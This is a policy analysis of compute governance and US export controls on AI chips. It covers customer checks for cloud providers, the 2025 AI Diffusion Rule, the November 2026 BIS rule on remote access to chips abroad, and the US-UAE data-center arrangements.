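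The number of countries that have to take part depends heavily on the threshold. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, a 60-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 48,000 H100s, and few countries are likely to have that many in one place. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period takes 4,800. The November 2026 American rule, which serves export control, starts at roughly 750. A small group of countries might therefore be able to monitor the largest training runs, but checking who rents a few hundred chips requires the help of many more governments, or a condition that stays attached to the chips wherever they go.

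Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which the AI company DeepMind trained models across separate groups of chips, with comparable performance and about a hundredth of the usual communication between the groups. If developers can do this for the largest training runs, they could divide a run among data centers in several countries, and each provider might see only a job below its threshold.

### Cost, privacy and the threshold

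Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion in 2022 complying with financial-crime rules, which include customer checks. They expect a computing scheme to cost far less because banks have to check every customer, while a cloud provider would look closely only at the few who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments would also need staff. The American financial-crime agency had a budget of $229 million and funding for 350 people, which a small host country could not easily match for AI alone.

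Another complaint is that the checks duplicate what companies already do, since nobody signs a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars without looking into the other party. Heim and Egan agree that such inquiries are normal, but answer that some companies do only what the law requires and that private inquiries don't give a government consistent reports.

Egan and Heim rely on billing data. To catch a customer who splits a job among several providers, the providers would need to share some of that data, which raises privacy and competition-law problems. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. The pause-button plan intrudes more on privacy, since providers would log all access and collect documents about each project.

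Better algorithms pose a deeper problem. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁵ to catch it. Egan and Heim would have government and industry review the threshold regularly, and they note that it could also rise if society became better at handling the risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever a new model matched earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. Both proposals are sensible, but they weaken the reassurance about cost, because a lower threshold covers more customers, smaller providers and more host countries. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if efficiency improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

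Customer checks are hard to apply to operators that own the chips they use. Egan and Heim want large companies to keep records of their internal compute use, but think US regulators would probably need new legal authority to require this. In a host country, the state may own the operator, so one part of the government would be checking another. Belfield's proposed audits would apply to a data center regardless of who owns it, so they handle this case better than customer checks do.

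Even on-site inspectors can be fooled, though. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to their account, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. They advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and to confirm that the servers work.

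## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: chip access in return for safeguards

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required foreign data centers to check their customers in return for large supplies of American chips. Companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule was the first attempt to extend customer checks abroad by making them a condition of access to chips, and it grew out of a smaller programme that BIS had started in October 2024.

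### The Data Center Validated End User programme

A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has vetted, so exporters can ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS already ran such a scheme for companies in China and India, many of them in the chip industry. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended the scheme to data centers in countries where US law already required a licence for advanced chips, except countries under a US arms embargo.

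An operator that applied had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it. It also had to disclose its ties to governments, armed forces and organisations on the Entity List. BIS asked for the operator's plans for physical security, cybersecurity and monitoring, its method of identifying cloud tenants, and how much computing power each type of use required. The operator had to keep Chinese equipment out of the building and let American officials inspect it.

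Twice a year after approval, the operator would have reported its stock of chips, who its customers were and, in general terms, how they were using the computing power. These reports might have revealed a very large training run, but BIS set no threshold for reporting one and did not ask about safety testing. BIS could also have added conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the operator could sell to companies of concern.

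The host government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would weigh those assurances along with the country's own export controls. BIS did not prescribe the wording of the assurances. It expected the programme to attract about ten applications.

### Country groups and chip limits

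The Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Exceptions and caps determined how easily each country could get them.

Eighteen partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France, could import chips without a licence or a limit on quantity. The existing near-ban stayed in place for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Nearly all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap.

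BIS set the caps in TPP. At about 16,000 TPP for each H100, the rate implied by the figures in The Vanguard USA, the limits work out roughly as follows:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer without a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in a capped country | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 49,000 |
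| Ordinary licence with government assurances | The same | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 99,000 |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 317,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company based in the United States or a partner country | A share of the company's own computing power | No fixed number |

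A universal validated end user could build data centers almost anywhere under a single authorization. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

National validated end users needed a separate authorization for each country. BIS estimated how many chips developers would need to train the largest models, then set each company's limit at about the number the leaders had needed a year earlier. Chips sent to these companies did not count towards the country's cap.

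Under the rule, a data-center company in Kuala Lumpur that wanted 1,500 H100s in 2025 could have received them without a licence by signing a certificate for the exporter. An order for 30,000 would have required a licence and used about 60 percent of Malaysia's three-year cap. To own 100,000 by early 2026, the company would have had to become a national validated end user and accept the conditions attached to that status.

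### What approved data centers had to do

The chips' owner had to apply for authorization. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own authorization, and BIS could ask for written assurances from others involved, such as the owner of the building.

National validated end users would have sent BIS their customer lists twice a year, though BIS dropped the 2024 requirement to describe what each customer was doing. Universal validated end users would not have had to send customer lists. BIS would therefore have received the names of customers at a Malaysian-owned data center, while an American-owned one nearby would have had to report only its chips. Both kinds of company would have had to carry out due diligence on their users, keep the records for five years and show them to BIS on request.

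Owners in partner countries had a lighter duty. Before receiving chips under the licence exception, they had to certify that they would not rent a company based outside the partner group enough capacity to train one of the most advanced models. A German operator, for example, would have needed to find out where a customer and its ultimate parent were headquartered, but would not have had to name the customer to BIS. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the owner was receiving 253 million TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s.

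The training restriction applied to models that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the developer published the weights or an equally capable model was already openly available. Validated end users needed permission from BIS to train such a model in a capped country or for a company based in one. They could still run finished models for those customers and do a limited amount of further training.

A request for permission would have given BIS advance notice of a very large training run, but BIS would have received no notice of a run half that size in Malaysia, or of one ten times as large by a French company in France. The rule was much better suited to export control than to safety oversight, although BIS argued that slowing the spread of the most advanced models would leave time to understand their risks and develop safeguards.

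The security conditions were strict. Data centers had to meet the standard that US agencies set for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Either guards had to patrol around the clock or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to vet staff who entered unescorted and stop relying on Chinese AI chips. They also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of their chips. A host government might have seen this requirement as a precaution against itself. A company applying for national status had to explain how it could show that its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

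### The offer to governments

A capped country could raise its allocation by up to 100 percent if its government promised to protect the chips in line with American national security interests. The rule gave little more detail about the promise, and it did not require governments to pass a customer-check law, inspect data centers or send records to Washington. Companies could start the process by naming in a licence application the foreign officials BIS should contact.

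An arrangement with Washington could also open the national validated end user route, which would have helped a country with big projects far more than doubling its cap. The doubled cap would have allowed the whole country about 49,000 more H100s, while a single approved company could have had 317,000 by 2027. The rule is inconsistent about whether an arrangement was required. Its eligibility guidelines make one a condition, but its application procedure provides only that American officials "may" seek assurances before approving a company. If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the companies' status.

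No country is known to have given the assurances the rule called for. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given them was empty. Governments then had four months before the administration abandoned the rule, and after January 2025 they were dealing with a new president whose administration had not written it.

If the scheme had worked, many large data centers in host countries would have checked their customers and reported to BIS. The host state would have received chips but not the records, because operators did not have to send their customer lists to a national regulator and BIS had no duty to pass them on. A Malaysian regulator that wanted to know who was renting computing power in Johor would still have needed a domestic law or a clause in the arrangement with Washington, which a government could have requested because the terms were so open.

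### The arguments for and against the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. Requiring a licence worldwide would let it examine such purchases in any country. The bureau also expected operators to accept security conditions in return for the much larger quantities of chips available to approved companies, and it published the limits to 2027 so that operators could plan. Customers everywhere could keep using American models over the internet. *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, adds that the rule aimed to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

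That aim caused a large part of the opposition abroad. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, many capped countries opposed the rule. So did the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, who argued that it could push buyers towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the partners.

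The caps never took effect, so it is hard to judge how many countries would have turned to China. Countries without very large projects might never have reached 49,000 H100s, and the small-order exception would have covered many buyers. The objection about status didn't depend on the numbers, though, since Poland might have resented ranking below Germany even if it had got every chip it wanted.

The Commerce Department under President Trump adopted several of these complaints. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports the department's view that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The complaint about complexity is fair, because the rule had many overlapping routes and conflicting passages on government arrangements. BIS had estimated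 that the rule would add only 800 filings, but that estimate excludes the cost of bringing a data center up to the security standard.

### Eighteen months on the books

On 13 May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told BIS not to enforce the rule (Reed Smith, 2025). The department promised a simpler replacement and a formal notice of rescission. It issued neither that year, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

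In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet final, but that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule covered by the Act.

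Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a system based on order size instead of country. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would get quick approval. Operators of medium-sized installations would have to disclose their business activities and how they used their infrastructure, and admit American inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more, the host government would have to give security assurances and the operator would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* cites a document under which even firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments.

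The draft dropped the ranking of countries but still offered chips in return for disclosure, inspection and government promises. Commerce withdrew it on 13 March 2026. A former official told reporters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. A week earlier, the department had ruled out a return to the Diffusion Rule, calling it "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. The department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule eight months later, in the same document as the new controls on remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

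## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips abroad

When BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule, it dropped the country caps and focused on how much computing power a foreign data center supplies to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. If that exceeds a set amount, anyone selling chips to the data center needs a licence. The data center itself needs one if it takes on such customers later.

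BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. It is an interim final rule, so companies have to comply even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order by President Trump. The rule also tightens the conditions under which foreign factories may make Chinese-designed chips, which is separate from rented computing power.

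### Which chips and customers count

The controls on data centers are in a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its goods are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. A restricted-country company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries of Country Group D:5, the US arms-embargo list, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts. China, including Hong Kong, matters most. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm Katten, also lists Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Cambodia.

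The covered goods are advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The licence requirement also applies to a company that ships these goods from one foreign country to another or transfers them within one, so a distributor in Taiwan has the same duty as an exporter in California. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) did the sums from the manufacturers' performance figures:

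| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), or about 95 servers with eight chips each. That is a small number for AI training. On the assumptions Heim and Egan used in 2023, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and about a year to perform 10²⁵. But BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can run a finished model on far fewer chips than it needed for training. The threshold is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, although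 that exception limited what one buyer could import in a year and the new threshold limits what customers can use.

Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough to link them. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka if the two sites work together. The rule is less clear when the customer rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators. If the customer runs one training job across all three, the sites arguably share a workload, but each operator may know only about its own 700 chips.

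It is also unclear whether BIS adds together the computing power of different customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while WilmerHale describes counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold under WilmerHale's description but not under BIS's wording. A cautious operator will probably count their chips together.

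### Working for a restricted company

The words "to or for" extend the rule to indirect supply. Katten explains that the rule covers customers that train models for restricted-country companies or provide models to them. If a South Korean AI company rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Beijing, the provider is over the threshold even if the client never logs in to its machines.

A provider therefore has to find out who is paying for the chips and who the work is for. The general identity check in the 2024 cloud proposal did not require the second. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

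BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Systems that suggest products in an online shop or choose the feed in a video app can qualify. The system has to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems containing generative models do not qualify.

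The exception could be hard to police. A Chinese video company might run its feed on 2,000 rented chips during the day and train a chatbot on them at night, when fewer people are watching videos. The training would disqualify the company, but the provider's bill would look the same. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word, monitor how the hardware behaves, or get access to the customer's code.

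### The two-layer check

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows, so it might prefer not to ask. BIS addresses this in a note to section 744.24. An exporter that claims not to know must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS.

The data center thus checks its tenants, and the chip seller reviews those checks. The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country. BIS included this requirement to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. It is broader than the test for needing a licence. For example, a 20 percent Chinese shareholding should come up in the check, but it would not by itself make the tenant a restricted-country company.

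If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. An operator whose national privacy law stops it from naming customers is therefore in much the same position as one that is hiding a prohibited use, unless it can satisfy the exporter in some other way.

Before the new rule, BIS's guidance of May 2025 only encouraged exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The new rule abolishes the Data Center Validated End User programme and its twice-yearly customer lists, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Instead, the exporter keeps the records and BIS can ask for them. The operator no longer has to file regularly with a foreign government, but BIS may not learn who the customers are until it has a reason to look.

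Banks have begun making their own checks. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks are asking data-center clients in Southeast Asia who uses their chips. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for the Chinese company ByteDance. A bank worried about its loan can ask questions for as long as the loan lasts, whereas a chip seller has the most influence before delivery.

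### One sale, from exporter to tenant

Suppose an operator in Osaka orders from an American server maker 250 servers containing 2,000 H100s. Before shipping, the server maker asks who the tenants are, who owns them, whom they work for and how much capacity each will get. The operator names two tenants. A Japanese carmaker will rent 1,300 chips for its own research, and a Singaporean software company with a parent in Shenzhen will rent 700.

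The software company is a restricted-country company, but its 700 chips come to about 11.1 million TPP, so the server maker can ship without a licence under section 744.24. It keeps the operator's answers on file. It also has to tell the operator to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance and inform it that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorization. If the software company had wanted 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, the server maker would have needed a licence before shipping.

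A year later the carmaker gives up 100 chips and the software company takes them over. The operator needs a licence for this, even though no hardware has moved and the server maker isn't involved, because BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country. The operator would also need a licence if a Chinese company bought the carmaker.

The server maker's knowledge counts at the time of the sale. After that, BIS depends on the operator to come forward, or on the next exporter to question the operator when it orders more chips. An operator that expects to buy new hardware every year or two has a strong reason to keep its records in order, but one that has already bought all it needs has less reason to.

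The operator's duty would also be harder to assign if Osaka were a colocation site. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A colocation operator has the servers on its premises but would have to ask the tenant that owns them who is using them.

### Customers already in the building

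Some data centers were already renting large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule. If they want to continue, they have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

The 90-day provision requires operators to have a licence by the deadline, so an operator that applies in time could still miss it if BIS is slow. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define the "significant" computing power that brings an existing service under the provision, or identify the legal prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from. The 12 million TPP threshold is the obvious candidate for the definition. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the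 transition. For example, a contract signed in October for chips that arrive in January may or may not count as an existing service.

### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users unacceptably high in these countries. According to National Law Review, the four Asian countries rose rapidly in the ranking of importers of American AI chips after the US tightened its controls on China. Chinese customers used some of those chips remotely, and some probably went on to China.

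If the operator in the example moved from Osaka to the Malaysian state of Johor, the server maker would need a licence even if every tenant were Malaysian. The exception is for recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent that is. An American cloud company could build there without a licence under this provision if its supplier sent BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) links to the reporting instructions and warns that they may change.

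Section 744.24 also applies to American-owned data centers, so one in Johor has to count its Chinese customers in the same way as a Malaysian-owned one. American companies may also lose their advantage, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has talked about restricting the data centers they run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate licence requirement, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities.

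BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their standing in the export-control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports. The summary of the rule does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want to become a channel for evading them, according to The Insider. Singapore could face these measures if Washington decides that this position tolerates evasion.

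On 23 November 2026, four days after the rule, the US added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to a list of recent notices on the same page as PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). The listing cites national security and foreign policy only in general terms, so it is weak evidence that BIS was punishing companies for evading the rule.

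### No training reports and no role for the host's regulator

BIS justifies the rule partly by the dangers of advanced models, including their potential to help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But neither its summary nor the law firms' accounts describe a duty to report a large training run by a permitted customer. A French company could train the world's largest model at a data center in Norway, and the rule would not require anyone to tell BIS or the French or Norwegian government.

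The rule serves export control but does very little for safety oversight. The reports BIS requires concern recommender systems and shipments to American-owned recipients. A licence application for a Chinese customer might mention a planned training run, but the application is required only because of where the customer comes from. If the drug company in the earlier example were Swiss, it would pass the ownership check and no regulator would hear about its model.

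The operator gives the records to the exporter, which keeps them for BIS, and host governments do not receive them. The published accounts mention no procedure for a country to substitute its own customer-check law for the American one. Such a law might still help. If Malaysia required its operators to verify customers and their owners, and inspected the results, an exporter would have better evidence that the answers were true. BIS would not have to accept that evidence, though, and the Malaysian buyer would still need a licence.

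The Diffusion Rule offered governments more chips in return for their assurances, whereas the new rule mostly offers them the chance to avoid punishment. A government that wants better terms has to negotiate them separately with Washington, and the exception for preapproved entities in the Emirates shows that this is possible.

National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 by its terms also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have never left the country. A Chinese company that could not get remote access to 10,000 chips in Osaka might therefore try a data center in Virginia, unless another restriction applied to it. The 2024 cloud proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer. Foreign governments can fairly ask why their operators must turn away business that an American data center might accept.

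### The argument over BIS's authority

For years, BIS told cloud companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. WilmerHale, which quotes that guidance, considers the new rule a significant exception to it and doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly authorises the whole rule.

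BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would fill the gap by extending the 2018 law so that BIS could restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If it is still unfinished when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

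An opponent can argue that BIS's request to Congress for this power shows that it did not already have it. The request is some evidence of that, but agencies also ask for new laws to remove doubt about powers they think they have. BIS presents section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls" and wrote it as a limit on what companies may do with exported goods, a kind of limit that export law has long contained.

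That defence seems strongest for the exporter's duty at sale, because there is a shipment for BIS to license. It is weaker when an operator assigns 100 installed chips to a new customer and BIS calls this a transfer. It is weaker still for the 90-day provision, since some of the operators affected may have changed nothing. A court could reject the controls on existing services and leave the two-layer check in place. Operators would then still have to identify their customers whenever they wanted new chips.

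BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was also split over whether to issue the rule.

### Whether some rentals were already illegal

BIS also claims that an older control, section 744.23, already covered some rentals. Since October 2023, that section has required a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS considers chips to be for such an entity if the entity buys them or is the main remote user of the data center, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves.

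The old and new tests catch different cases:

| Data center | Chinese customer's share | Older control, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 (75 percent) | Licence | No licence |
| 2,000 H100s | 700 (35 percent) | No licence | No licence |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,200 (60 percent) | Licence | Licence |
| 100,000 H100s | 10,000 (10 percent) | No licence | Licence |

National Law Review calls this reading retroactive and expects it to surprise companies in China and Southeast Asia, because the 2023 rule did not expressly say that renting out a chip's computing power made the chip "for" the customer. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also says that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. Many operators built their businesses on that understanding, and BIS's guidance on cloud services supported it.

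BIS's June 2026 guidance gives it some support. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed that chips for restricted-country companies need a licence anywhere outside the United States. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so BIS had never suspended it. The guidance establishes where the requirement applies, but not whether it covers rentals. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that genuine data-center operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using their chips. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could have taken that as permission to continue.

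BIS does not claim that every rental to a Chinese company broke the law. An operator that set aside a whole building for one Chinese customer before ordering the chips has more reason to worry than a large cloud company with a few Chinese accounts. A licence under the 90-day provision might make the first operator's service lawful from then on, but it might not excuse the earlier purchases. If the operator discloses those purchases, it may be admitting to a violation that a court would not have recognised.

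### The January 2026 rule for chips in China

BIS had already made checks on remote users a licence condition in January 2026, when it began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau case by case. Before then, it had presumed it would refuse such licences. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists other strict conditions, including proof of sufficient supply in the United States and independent American testing of the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.

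The Federal Register text (2026) requires the "ultimate consignee", the company in China that receives the chips, to check its customers. It must keep out certain remote users, including organisations that other export controls already bar. According to Pillsbury, the conditions also cover the physical security of the chips. BIS was therefore demanding customer checks from data centers in China ten months before it generally expected them from data centers elsewhere. However, the January conditions apply only to buyers that want a licence for those chips, and they do not cover a Chinese company that rents capacity in Malaysia or Japan.

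The two rules fit together awkwardly. BIS decides case by case whether an exporter can ship H200s to a company in Shanghai, and also whether an operator in Osaka can rent 758 H200s to the same company. Egan and Heim reason that a rental can be cut off, while an exported chip cannot. If so, BIS should find the Osaka application easier to approve.

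## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: customer checks by bilateral deal

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have bargained directly with Washington for their chips. On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration told BIS not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents announced plans for a very large group of data centers in Abu Dhabi. The deal includes a promise about customer checks. The UAE has since won easier access to American chips than any other country in the Middle East, while Saudi Arabia still depends on licences.

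### The Abu Dhabi campus

G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. The campus will have 5 gigawatts of capacity and be the largest outside the United States, according to the Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Lennart Heim, who co-wrote several of the proposals described earlier, estimated that this capacity would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*.

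That many B200s come to about 90 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for the whole country was 790 million TPP through 2027. On the assumptions Heim and Egan used in 2023, the full campus could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 hours if all its chips worked on one job. The first 500 megawatts would need about five days. The operators will divide the chips among many customers, so real runs will take longer, but a very large one could still finish within the 15 days that the 2024 cloud proposal gave a provider to report it.

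The Commerce Department's announcement covers customer checks in one sentence. The two countries will "enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols" to regulate access to the campus's computing power, which only US hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud services) and approved cloud providers may use. Elsewhere, the announcement mentions "large enterprises" as occupants but doesn't explain whether they would rent directly or through a cloud company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers and manage the cloud services.

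These terms restrict who may sell the computing power much more than who may buy it. The campus is meant to serve everyone within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half the world's population. A bank in Mumbai or a ministry in Cairo could buy from an American cloud company there. The announcement does not exclude Chinese companies by name.

The framework behind the campus is the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), published by the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes it as a set of joint commitments to protect technology. The United States also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there, and the two governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the framework and monitor progress.

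The announcements leave out most of what a provider would need to know to do the checks, including what evidence a customer must produce, whether the provider must ask about its customers' customers, who keeps the records, and what happens to a provider that does the checks incorrectly. They also do not mention any duty to report a large training run.

### Audits, assurances and live monitoring

Two weeks later, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington described a "Regulated Technology Environment", which requires approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology to follow extensive rules on physical security and cybersecurity (Al Otaiba, 2025). Auditors and outside validators would check the organisations regularly, and both governments would oversee the arrangement.

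Guards and firewalls mainly protect chips from theft and intruders, and do much less to stop a paying customer who has a valid login and a false identity. The ambassador said the arrangement would prevent "unauthorized access", which might include remote customers, but he did not describe an identity check. His description also covers only Emirati organisations. A Microsoft data center on the same campus would presumably be subject to American law and its own agreements.

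Microsoft and G42 had already made an agreement in April 2024 as part of a $1.5 billion partnership. They call it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although the parties to the partnership are the companies, which consulted closely with the two governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. A company can hardly comply with export controls without knowing something about its customers, so the agreement probably involves some customer checks. The embassy does not describe these checks or mention training-run reports under "responsible AI".

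G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and every "token" (a small piece of text or other data that a model processes). It gives American partners a live view of the chips and verifies that only authorised users have access. If it works as described, it would go further than any American rule discussed so far, because an exporter under the November 2026 rule learns about a data center's customers mainly when it sells chips.

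A system that tracks every workload could also measure how much computation a customer had used for training, but the embassy presents it only as a way to keep out unauthorised users. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework", which suggests that G42 could withdraw or change it.

| Arrangement | Published terms on customers | Published terms on training runs |
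|---|---|---|
| May 2025 framework | Both governments will improve KYC checks; American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers have access | None |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Audits, outside validation and oversight to prevent unauthorised access | None |
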